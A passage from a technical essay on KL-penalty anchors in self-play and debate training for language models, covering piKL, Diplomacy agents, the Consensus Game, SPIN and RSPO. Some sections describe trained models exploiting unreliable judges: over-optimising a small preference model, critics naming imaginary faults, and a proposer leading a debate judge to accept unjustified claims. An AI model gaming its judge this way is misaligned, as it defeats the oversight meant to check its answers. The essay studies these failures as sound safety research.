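| None | A stays at 70%, B at 30% | Both approach 100% |

If the trainer keeps refreshing the anchor copy, the penalty slows the player down without limiting how far it can go. In each round, the player reaches its best policy under the penalty, which multiplies the odds of B by 2.72, and the trainer copies that policy as the new anchor. B goes from 30% to 53.8%, then to 76.0%, 89.6% and 95.9%. Four rounds at λ = 1 take the player exactly as far as one fixed anchor at λ = 0.25.

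Of the bottom three options in the table, only a fixed anchor at the player's own starting point restores a harmless difference after a disturbance, although all three look equally good at preserving one. Suppose an unreliable judge happens to favour diagrams for a few updates. A player that used to prefer algebra gradually returns to it once the judge's errors even out, provided its anchor is fixed at its own starting point. With a refreshed copy or no anchor, nothing pulls the player back, and random errors can add up over a long run.

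Anchoring each player to its own starting model also preserves that model's weaknesses. B keeps giving the wrong answer 46% of the time at λ = 1, because its anchor favours that answer. A developer could reduce this problem by starting with separate anchors and weakening the penalty over time. The players would then have different approaches early on, and the reward would have more influence later.

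Game theory researchers loosen anchors in both of these ways, for a related reason. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes algorithms for two-player zero-sum games that pull each player towards a "magnet", another name for an anchor. The pull changes the game's equilibrium, but the algorithms eventually reach an equilibrium of the original game if the magnet slowly follows the player or the pull weakens over time.

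That guarantee applies when a strategy is a plan for the whole game. It doesn't cover strategies that set the choice at each decision separately, which is how a language model generates tokens. Methods that use such strategies have still performed surprisingly well in the board game Stratego.

A shared anchor can still preserve variety within each player if the anchor is varied. According to Jacob and colleagues, AlphaStar's developers used a KL penalty towards a model of human play partly to preserve strategic diversity. The usual penalty protects variety fairly weakly, though, because it increases only a little when a player drops something the anchor often does. Player A could stop answering 18 altogether and still be only 0.36 nats from its anchor. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the anchor to the player, would make the penalty for dropping an answer infinite.

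### When the reward depends on the opponent

So far, each answer has had a fixed reward. In a debate, an answer's reward depends on the opponent, so each player's policy depends on both players' anchors.

Suppose A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins a point from B if they match, and B wins a point from A if they don't. Without a penalty, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Now let A's anchor choose heads 70% of the time and B's 30%. At λ = 1, the equilibrium has A choosing heads 51% of the time and B 29%. A stays near 50% because its anchor favours heads, while B's frequent tails give A a nearly equal incentive to choose tails.

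At λ = 0.25, A chooses heads 46% of the time and B 44%. The gap between their log-odds, which stayed at 1.69 when the reward was fixed, falls to 0.90 at λ = 1 and 0.10 at λ = 0.25. Separate anchors don't guarantee any particular difference between opponents, because the game can shrink or widen it.

The full piKL algorithm finds such equilibria through repeated play:

1. Each player calculates the average reward, Q(a), that each action would have earned against the opponents' past choices.
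2. It sets the probability of each action in proportion to exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)). The number κ shrinks towards zero, so this approaches the best-response formula.
3. Each player draws an action from its new policy, and everyone sees the result.
4. After many rounds, each player's final policy is the average of all the policies it used.

Jacob and colleagues prove that a player's total regret under its penalised objective grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its average regret goes to zero. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies approach an equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. If every anchor gives all actions equal probability, this equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium, an older model of imperfect players who make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

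There is also a proven limit on how far a player can move from its anchor. Once the average regret has vanished, the KL divergence between the player's average policy and its anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. A player that copies its anchor incurs no penalty, so moving away is worthwhile only if the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty, which is λ times the divergence. The reward can't rise by more than D, so the penalty can't exceed D.

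This limit is often loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.25, it allows a divergence of 4 nats. But player B from the earlier example would be only 1.2 nats from its anchor if it answered 24 every time, so the limit doesn't restrict B. The limit matters more for long outputs, where the divergence can be far larger. At λ = 0.02, it allows 50 nats for a whole answer, or an average of 0.1 nats per token for a 500-token answer.

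Staying close to an anchor makes a player easier to exploit. Jacob and colleagues show a limit on this for two-player zero-sum games. Each player has a value λβ, where β is log(1/p) and p is the probability of its anchor's least likely action. Neither player could gain more than the larger of these two values by changing only its own policy. In the game of heads and tails, β is 1.2, so the limit at λ = 0.25 is 0.30 points. The most that either player could actually gain is 0.12 points.

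For language, this guarantee is almost useless. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token statements, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and β is at least 1,151. To guarantee that no player could gain more than 0.1, λ would have to be below 0.0001. However, a step in the proof gives a more useful bound. A player that switches to any particular policy gains at most λ times that policy's divergence from the anchor. The player therefore probably hasn't missed a better argument that its anchor was reasonably likely to write, but it may have missed one that its anchor would almost never write.

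### Players with the same anchor but different strengths

A developer can also make players differ by changing λ while keeping the same anchor. With a shared 50/50 anchor, a player at λ = 1 gives the better answer 73.1% of the time, while one at λ = 0.25 gives it 98.2% of the time. When the answers earn equal reward, both players follow the anchor and behave identically. Changing λ produces versions of the same player that pursue reward more or less strongly, whereas different anchors can produce players with different approaches.

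*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a range of KL anchor strengths to represent different kinds of human player. Its method, DiL-piKL, draws a new strength, λ, for each player in every round of planning. The higher λ is, the more closely the player follows the human anchor and the less it prioritizes winning.

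The mixture of λ values allows for occasional serious mistakes that a single λ would almost rule out. Suppose the anchor gives two moves equal probability, and half the players have λ = 1 while the other half have λ = 0.25. If one move is worth 1 point less than the other, the players choose it 14% of the time on average, the same as with a single λ of 0.56. If it is worth 4 points less, they still choose it 0.9% of the time on average, compared with 0.08% for the single λ.

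DiL-piKL also lets a player choose its own move with a different anchor strength from those it expects of others. On most turns, Bakhtin and colleagues' agent assumed that every player's λ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, then chose its own move with λ = 0.0001. This meant it could prepare for opponents who play like people while being less strongly anchored itself. A language-model trainer could try something similar by holding the opponent close to its anchor and letting the main player move further from its own.

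Bakhtin and colleagues also proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the policies themselves, not just their averages, converge to the single equilibrium of the penalised game. That would rule out a final model that is still cycling between strategies, but the proof is for DiL-piKL's update rule, which ordinary gradient training of a neural network doesn't follow.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

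A game in which the players share a goal can have several equilibria, so the starting point may matter even if the anchors are the same. Suppose two players each earn 1 only if they give the same answer, and both anchors choose answer X 70% of the time. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.25, there are two stable outcomes, one where both players choose X 99% of the time and one where they choose it only 7% of the time, because a player who switched alone would earn less. At λ = 0.4, only the outcome favoring X remains, with both players choosing it 96% of the time. In this game, a shared anchor therefore removes the effect of different starting weights only if the penalty is strong enough.

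The guarantees are also weaker in such games. piKL's overall play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a looser condition than an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) explains that a Nash equilibrium requires players to choose independently, while a coarse correlated equilibrium lets them coordinate, for instance through a shared signal. For example, two players would always match if they both chose X in half the rounds and both chose Y in the rest. If each then kept only its own average policy, 50% X and 50% Y, they would match half the time.

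Language has the same problem of multiple equilibria. Two people could agree to call blue things "purple" and purple things "green" and still understand each other perfectly. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) uses piKL with separate anchors for the speaker and the listener to find an equilibrium close to the words' usual meanings. The anchors allow "some of the cookies" to mean all of them. At the equilibrium, the listener takes "some" to mean "not all", as people usually do, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

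In four simple reference games, with both models at their best settings, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.960 with human judgments, compared with 0.951 for a standard alternative. This difference is small. The more relevant result for training is that an anchor can guide players towards a sensible convention without fixing exactly what they do.

### The Consensus Game

Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, applied separate anchors to question answering. They started from the observation that a language model can give one answer when asked a question and then reject that answer when asked whether it is correct. Their game has two players, a generator and a discriminator:

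1. A coin toss decides whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer. Only the generator sees the result.
2. The generator chooses from a list of possible answers.
3. The discriminator sees the chosen answer and guesses which way the coin fell.
4. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong.

The players can win without telling the truth. When the question is where Barack Obama was born, the generator could choose Nairobi whenever it is supposed to answer correctly and Honolulu whenever it is supposed to answer incorrectly. If the discriminator used the same code, both players would always win.

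The anchors are meant to prevent such codes. The generator's anchor is based on how likely the model is to give each answer when prompted for a correct or an incorrect one. The discriminator's anchor is based on the model's judgment of each answer. Both anchors come from the same fixed weights with different prompts. piKL adjusts the two sets of probabilities for 5,000 rounds, with λ = 0.1 for both players, and the final probabilities are used to rank the answers. Each round takes about 40 microseconds, so the game adds roughly a fifth of a second per question.

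The table gives the results for LLaMA-13B. Ordinary ranking chooses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, without the adjustments that produce the generator's anchor.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary ranking | Generator's anchor | Discriminator's anchor | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
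| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE Middle (reading) | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE High (harder reading) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

After the game, the discriminator was more accurate than either anchor on five of the six tests, by 2.1 to 3.9 points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it also beat both anchors on five tests, by 1.4 to 3.3 points, but fell half a point short on MMLU. The discriminator could beat a good anchor even when the other was much worse, as on ARC Easy.

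The gains over ordinary ranking are larger, reaching 14.9 points on RACE High, but most of that gain was already present in the generator's anchor. The comparison also lacks a simple control that multiplies the two anchors' scores. One baseline multiplied the model's unadjusted scores, rather than the adjusted scores that serve as anchors, and scored about the same as ordinary ranking on most tests.

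When the model had to write its own answers, the game helped less. On school mathematics problems, the 13-billion-parameter model's discriminator scored 23.0% after the game, compared with 22.5% for a majority vote among the same 20 samples. The smaller model's generator scored 13.0%, below the vote's 14.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the larger model's generator scored 39.8%, but the discriminator's anchor already scored 39.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

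The two players ended up almost equally accurate despite their different anchors. On ARC Easy with the smaller model, the generator's anchor scored 69.5% and the discriminator's 52.5%, but after the game the players scored 71.6% and 71.5%. Across all the multiple-choice tests, their final scores never differed by more than 0.7 points. The game rewards agreement, so this was the intended result. It also means separate anchors won't keep players different if the reward for agreeing is strong enough.

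The larger model's failure on HHH shows why each player's anchor strength matters. With equal strengths, the weaker generator pulled the discriminator away from better judgments, and accuracy fell 8.1 points below the discriminator's anchor. Jacob, Shen and colleagues then lowered the generator's λ to 0.01 and raised the discriminator's to 1, so that the generator moved further from its anchor than the discriminator did. Accuracy rose to 70.6%, slightly above the discriminator's anchor. They chose this setting for one test of 200 questions, and a developer without an answer key would have to decide in advance which player to trust.

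## Do anchors stop players from drifting in practice?

In the board game Diplomacy, a fixed anchor kept self-play agents close to human conventions. Fixed anchors have also improved language models that train against copies of themselves. But nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between two debaters with separate anchors and two that share one.

Players can drift in several ways, and an anchor affects each of them differently:

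- They can drift away from human language or conventions. A penalty towards a model of human behaviour works directly against this.
- They can drift towards tricks that win over the judge. An anchor holds back a trick only if the anchor model rarely uses it.
- They can drift towards each other. Separate anchors work against this, while a shared anchor makes it happen faster.

### Human conventions in Diplomacy

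The clearest evidence comes from Bakhtin and colleagues, who compared an agent that only started from human play with agents that a KL penalty kept close to human play. They used Diplomacy without messages, where players can signal their intentions only through their moves and so rely on shared conventions.

In a two-player zero-sum game, unusual conventions don't hurt an agent. DORA, an earlier agent that learned from self-play alone, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full seven-player game, it did well against copies of itself but poorly against other agents.

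Starting from human play may not be enough to prevent drift. The agent DNVI starts with networks that imitate human games, then trains in self-play without a penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues' own agent, Diplodocus, uses the penalty throughout training. On each turn of a self-play game, it runs a DiL-piKL search with a fixed human-imitation model as every player's anchor. One network learns to predict the moves the search favours, and another learns to predict how well each player will do.

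During training, Bakhtin and colleagues measured how well each agent scored against six human-like opponents and how often its most likely order matched the human player's in about 630 human games. Both DNVI and DORA moved away from human play as they trained. The more strongly anchored version of Diplodocus improved its score substantially and still predicted human moves well. All the agents used the same search settings in this test, so the gap came from training. The anchoring penalty was the main difference between the training methods, though their search algorithms also differed in other ways.

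The next table gives scores in games against a varied population of agents. An average player scores 14.3%, and the standard errors are about 1 point.

| Agent | Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29 |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, with λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28 |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start; self-play keeps using the human policy network | 20 |
| BRBot | One player with no penalty learns against six that imitate people | 18 |
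| DNVI | Human start, no penalty | 15 |
| DORA | Random start, no penalty | 13 |

DNVI's human start gained it only two points over DORA, which had a random start, while the agents with a penalty scored at least 13 points more than DNVI. Diplodocus-Low did well even though some of its simulated players had almost no penalty, which suggests that not every player needs a strong anchor if its partners stay close to human play. However, every player had the same anchor model, so these results don't show what would happen if players had different anchors.

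Bakhtin and colleagues also ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, Diplodocus-Low 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength, and DORA ranked 32nd.

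The lead over DORA is nearly three standard errors, but the lead over BRBot is less than one. DNVI didn't take part, so the tournament doesn't show how an agent with a human start and no penalty would do with human partners. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to imitate an anchored policy. The policy came from a piKL search anchored to DipNet, a network that imitates human games, and DipNet also generated the positions. Training gave more weight to orders that the search valued highly. The model chooses orders one unit at a time because a player can have 34 units with about 26 possible orders each.

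Xu and colleagues report that the model plays better than Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, after training on 1.5% as much data. They estimated Cicero's data from its GPU use. Cicero also learned from an anchored search, so the comparison doesn't test the anchor. But the method does let a developer build an anchor's influence into the training data. A developer who ran the search with two different anchors and fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on each set of results would get two different players, although later training could still erase the difference.

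### Negotiation without an anchor

Language depends on shared conventions even more than Diplomacy does. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, cite earlier work in which self-play gradually made models harder for people to understand, even when the models were first trained on human dialogues. They describe two remedies. Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the negotiation game Deal or No Deal in 2017, alternated self-play with imitation of human dialogues. Others added a KL penalty towards a model trained on human text. Training each player with a varied population of partners might also help, but researchers have mostly tried this in games without language.

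Liao and colleagues tested whether a newer language model needed an anchor. They used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls that are worth different numbers of points to each player. The players talk, then privately submit the items they want, and both get nothing if their claims don't match. In the original, semi-competitive game, each player keeps its own points. Liao and colleagues added a cooperative version, where both players earn the combined total, and a strictly competitive one, where each player's reward is its own points minus the other's.

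In each round of training, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games. The trainer kept the dialogues with above-average scores, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process up to ten times. There was no KL penalty, and the main runs used no human dialogues.

| Average score | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With a person, before | With a person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
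| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The models clearly hadn't drifted too far for people to work with them. But most of the improvement came from following the rules and reaching agreements, which the untrained copies had managed in only 6.8% of their games. In semi-competitive games with people that ended in agreement, scores didn't rise as training went on. The models did become more consistent. In the semi-competitive game, the share of messages that misstated a value, proposed something impossible or contradicted the agreement fell from 27% to 6%.

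Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to its copy. They also suggest that self-play with a language model may resemble play against a population, because the model has learned from so many writers.

The filter also limits drift. Suppose it keeps a fraction f of the dialogues, and fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of those it keeps. Each kept dialogue then becomes 1/f times as likely, so the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is log(1/f). Keeping half the dialogues moves the policy by 0.69 nats, and keeping 7% moves it by 2.7. Ten rounds, one keeping 7% and nine keeping half, could therefore move it by at most 8.9 nats in total, measured over whole dialogues. Real fine-tuning can move a model further, because it generalises from a small number of examples.

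The models still showed signs of drift. In the semi-competitive game, their dialogues became shorter and their vocabulary shrank, while both grew in the cooperative game. In 89.6% of cooperative games between trained copies, the players reached a deal that neither could improve without hurting the other. When the models played with people, this fell to 38.0%. Human mistakes explain some of the gap, but the models may also have learned habits that worked best with a copy.

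Self-play scores can hide such drift. In a semi-competitive run that began with fine-tuning on GPT-4's dialogues, the model's average score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6 between the second and third rounds. Its score against a copy of itself fell only from 5.8 to 5.6.

In the strictly competitive game, the models became better at reaching agreements with their copies but no better at playing against GPT-4. Debate is also strictly competitive, but this result may not carry over. Talking is useless in this version of the negotiation game because two rational players with opposite interests have no reason to believe each other, whereas debaters talk to convince a judge.

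### Anchors that move with the player

Training methods for language models often replace the anchor with the player's latest version after each round. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, studied one such method, SPIN. In each round of SPIN, the model learns to prefer human-written answers to answers from its previous version, which also serves as the anchor. Alami and colleagues added a pull towards the original base model, so the total penalty is

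α KL(π‖previous) + (1 − α) KL(π‖base)

This has the same effect as a single anchor that gives each answer a probability proportional to

previous^α × base^(1 − α)

Even a weak pull towards the base model limits how far a player can drift in a long run, although it makes little difference in a short one. Suppose the reward raises the log-odds of some answer by 1 in each round. With α = 1, the anchor is the previous version, and the log-odds rise by 3 after three rounds and by 100 after a hundred. With α = 0.95, they rise by 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² = 2.85 after three rounds but can never rise by more than 20, which is 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.8, the limit is 5.

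The same arithmetic applies to the gap between two players' log-odds. If both players have the same reward and the same base model in their anchors, the gap shrinks by 5% per round at α = 0.95, leaving about 86% of it after three rounds and 36% after twenty. If each player's anchor uses its own starting model instead of the base model, the gap does not change.

When Alami and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with α below 0.8, the strong pull towards the base kept the models so close to it that their scores barely improved from round to round. This effect is stronger than the simple case predicts, since α = 0.8 should still allow 81% of the movement over three rounds. However, SPIN has no fixed reward, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

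Alami and colleagues therefore used α = 0.95. They report that the penalty helped "at least on certain tasks", mainly questions about the humanities and science. Taking the rejected answers from the model's last two versions, instead of only the latest, also helped. After three rounds, this change raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.7% to 47.6% and the school mathematics score from 18.1% to 21.2%. Older opponents may therefore stabilise training as well as anchors do.

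*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a fixed anchor. Tang and colleagues started from SPPO, a self-play method in which a small preference model compares a language model's answers with those of its latest version. SPPO already measures each update against the latest policy, so it works much like training with a refreshed anchor. They added a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model and tried several ways of measuring the distance from it.

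The table shows results for Mistral 7B after three rounds. The win rate is corrected for length and comes from AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of answers to instructions. Self-BLEU measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, so lower values mean more varied answers.

| Penalty towards the fixed model | Win rate (%) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 30.0 | 0.739 |
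| KL from the player to the anchor | 34.2 | 0.691 |
| KL in both directions | 35.4 | 0.714 |

Without the fixed anchor, the win rate began to fall after the third round. Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for nine rounds, but its best result was only 29.2%. The fixed anchor also made answers more varied over time. Self-BLEU fell from 0.747 to 0.691 between the first and third rounds with the usual KL penalty, and rose slightly without one.

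The usual KL penalty protects variety only weakly, so the gain in variety may seem surprising. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference model, trained on varied text, already had several common ways of answering each prompt, and that staying close to it preserves some of them.

Strengthening a KL penalty measured from the anchor to the player, the reverse of the usual direction, made answers shorter and lowered the win rate when that penalty was used alone. The best result for Mistral combined this penalty at a strength of 0.1 with the usual one at 0.5.

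Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty, which may account for some of the 7-point advantage. The gain was smaller with other models, at 4.9 points for Llama 8B and 1.3 for Gemma 2B. Their measure of variety compares one model's answers with each other, so two players with the same anchor could each give varied answers and still have the same strengths and blind spots.

### Tricks that win over the judge

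A fixed anchor probably helped in RSPO because the preference model was unreliable. That model had only 0.4 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues believe that SPPO declined because the player over-optimised for the model's verdicts. With the fixed anchor and this small preference model, Llama 8B did about as well as it did with an 8-billion-parameter preference model and no anchor, so an anchor can apparently compensate for some of a judge's weaknesses.

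How well this works depends on how often the anchor model already uses a trick. Suppose the anchor gives the right answer 30% of the time and uses some trick once in 10,000 answers. Giving the right answer and using the trick each earn 0.3 more than not doing so, and the player makes the two choices independently.

| | Anchor | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | 30% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
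| Uses the trick | 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

At λ = 0.1, the player learns most of what it can from the reward about right answers and hardly ever uses the trick. At λ = 0.02, it learns both. But the penalty depends on how often the anchor makes an argument, not on whether the argument is honest. At λ = 0.1, a valid argument that the anchor makes once in 10,000 answers would stay rare, while a misleading habit that appears in 30% of the anchor's answers would grow to 90%. Naming imaginary faults may be such a habit, since the small critics in RLAC often did it early in training.

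In their debate experiments, Kenton and colleagues relied on an opponent and a word limit to protect the judge. Without an opponent, the judge gradually stopped checking the proposer's work properly. Its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it accepted claims that the proposer hadn't justified. The judge's weights never changed, so its behavior changed entirely because of what the proposer had learned to write.

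Kenton and colleagues mention constrained optimisation as an alternative to debate, but think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve because it uses the model's own abilities to help the judge. An anchor becomes more restrictive as a model improves, because the model has more to gain from behaviour its anchor rarely shows. A developer could use both, but these experiments don't show whether an anchor would have made the word limit unnecessary.

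### Separate anchors for each debater

Researchers have partly tested giving each debater its own anchor. The Consensus Game gave its two players different anchors but didn't train any weights. In RLAC, the generator and critic each had their own anchor, but the trainer replaced both anchors every round, so neither model stayed tied to its starting point. Guan and Hou anchored the prover to the base model and left the estimator without an anchor, but the prover barely changed.

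None of these experiments compared separate anchors with a shared one, so the prediction that separate anchors will keep trained debaters different rests on theory. The evidence that a fixed anchor can keep a single policy near its reference supports the prediction indirectly.

A direct test would fine-tune one base model in two ways, producing models A and B that are about equally accurate but solve problems differently. It would then vary the players' starting points and anchors independently. If the theory is right, and apart from any differences that come from their roles, the players should behave as follows:

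| | Both anchored to the base | One anchored to A, the other to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both start from the base | They stay alike | They grow apart |
| One starts from A, the other from B | They grow alike | They stay different |

With enough training, the results in each column should become the same regardless of the starting point. If they don't, the players' initial weights have a more lasting effect than the formula predicts. Each player needs its own adapter in all four conditions, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the anchors with the effect of sharing weights.

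A and B might also be better anchors than the base, for instance because they have had more practice at mathematics. Adding two conditions would test this, one with both players anchored to A and one with both anchored to B. Separate anchors would then have to beat the average of these two pairs, not just the pair anchored to the base. A developer who wants the best result would also care whether separate anchors beat the better of the two pairs.

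Every condition should use the same number of games, tokens and updates, with the same questions and judge. Each should also get the same amount of learning-rate tuning. Kenton and colleagues reduced their learning rate to a quarter of the usual value to keep debate training stable, but players that change more slowly will also lose their differences more slowly.

Each condition needs several random seeds because the effect may be small. Suppose proposer accuracy varies between repeated runs of the same condition with a standard deviation of 1 point. Debate added about 2 points in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and detecting a difference of that size between two groups of runs would take five or six runs per group. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 17 per group. Each column of the table contains two conditions, so three seeds per condition would give six runs for each choice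 of anchor. Pooling the two conditions only works if the starting point doesn't change the effect of the anchors.

The experiment should also test more than one anchor strength, because a strong penalty preserves the players' errors along with their differences, and a weak one may let the players become almost identical. Separate anchors are useful only if some strength in between keeps enough disagreement without losing too much accuracy.

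Compute is a smaller concern, because using two fixed anchors instead of one mainly means storing another frozen adapter.

The researchers should regularly have both players answer the same new questions alone, to measure how often exactly one of them is right. They should also measure proposer accuracy, the judge's accuracy, and each player's KL divergence from its anchor and from the other player. Swapping A and B between the proposer and critic roles would show whether one model is better suited to one role. The negotiation results suggest that each player should also face opponents and judges from outside its training run, because a pair can drift together without changing its self-play results.
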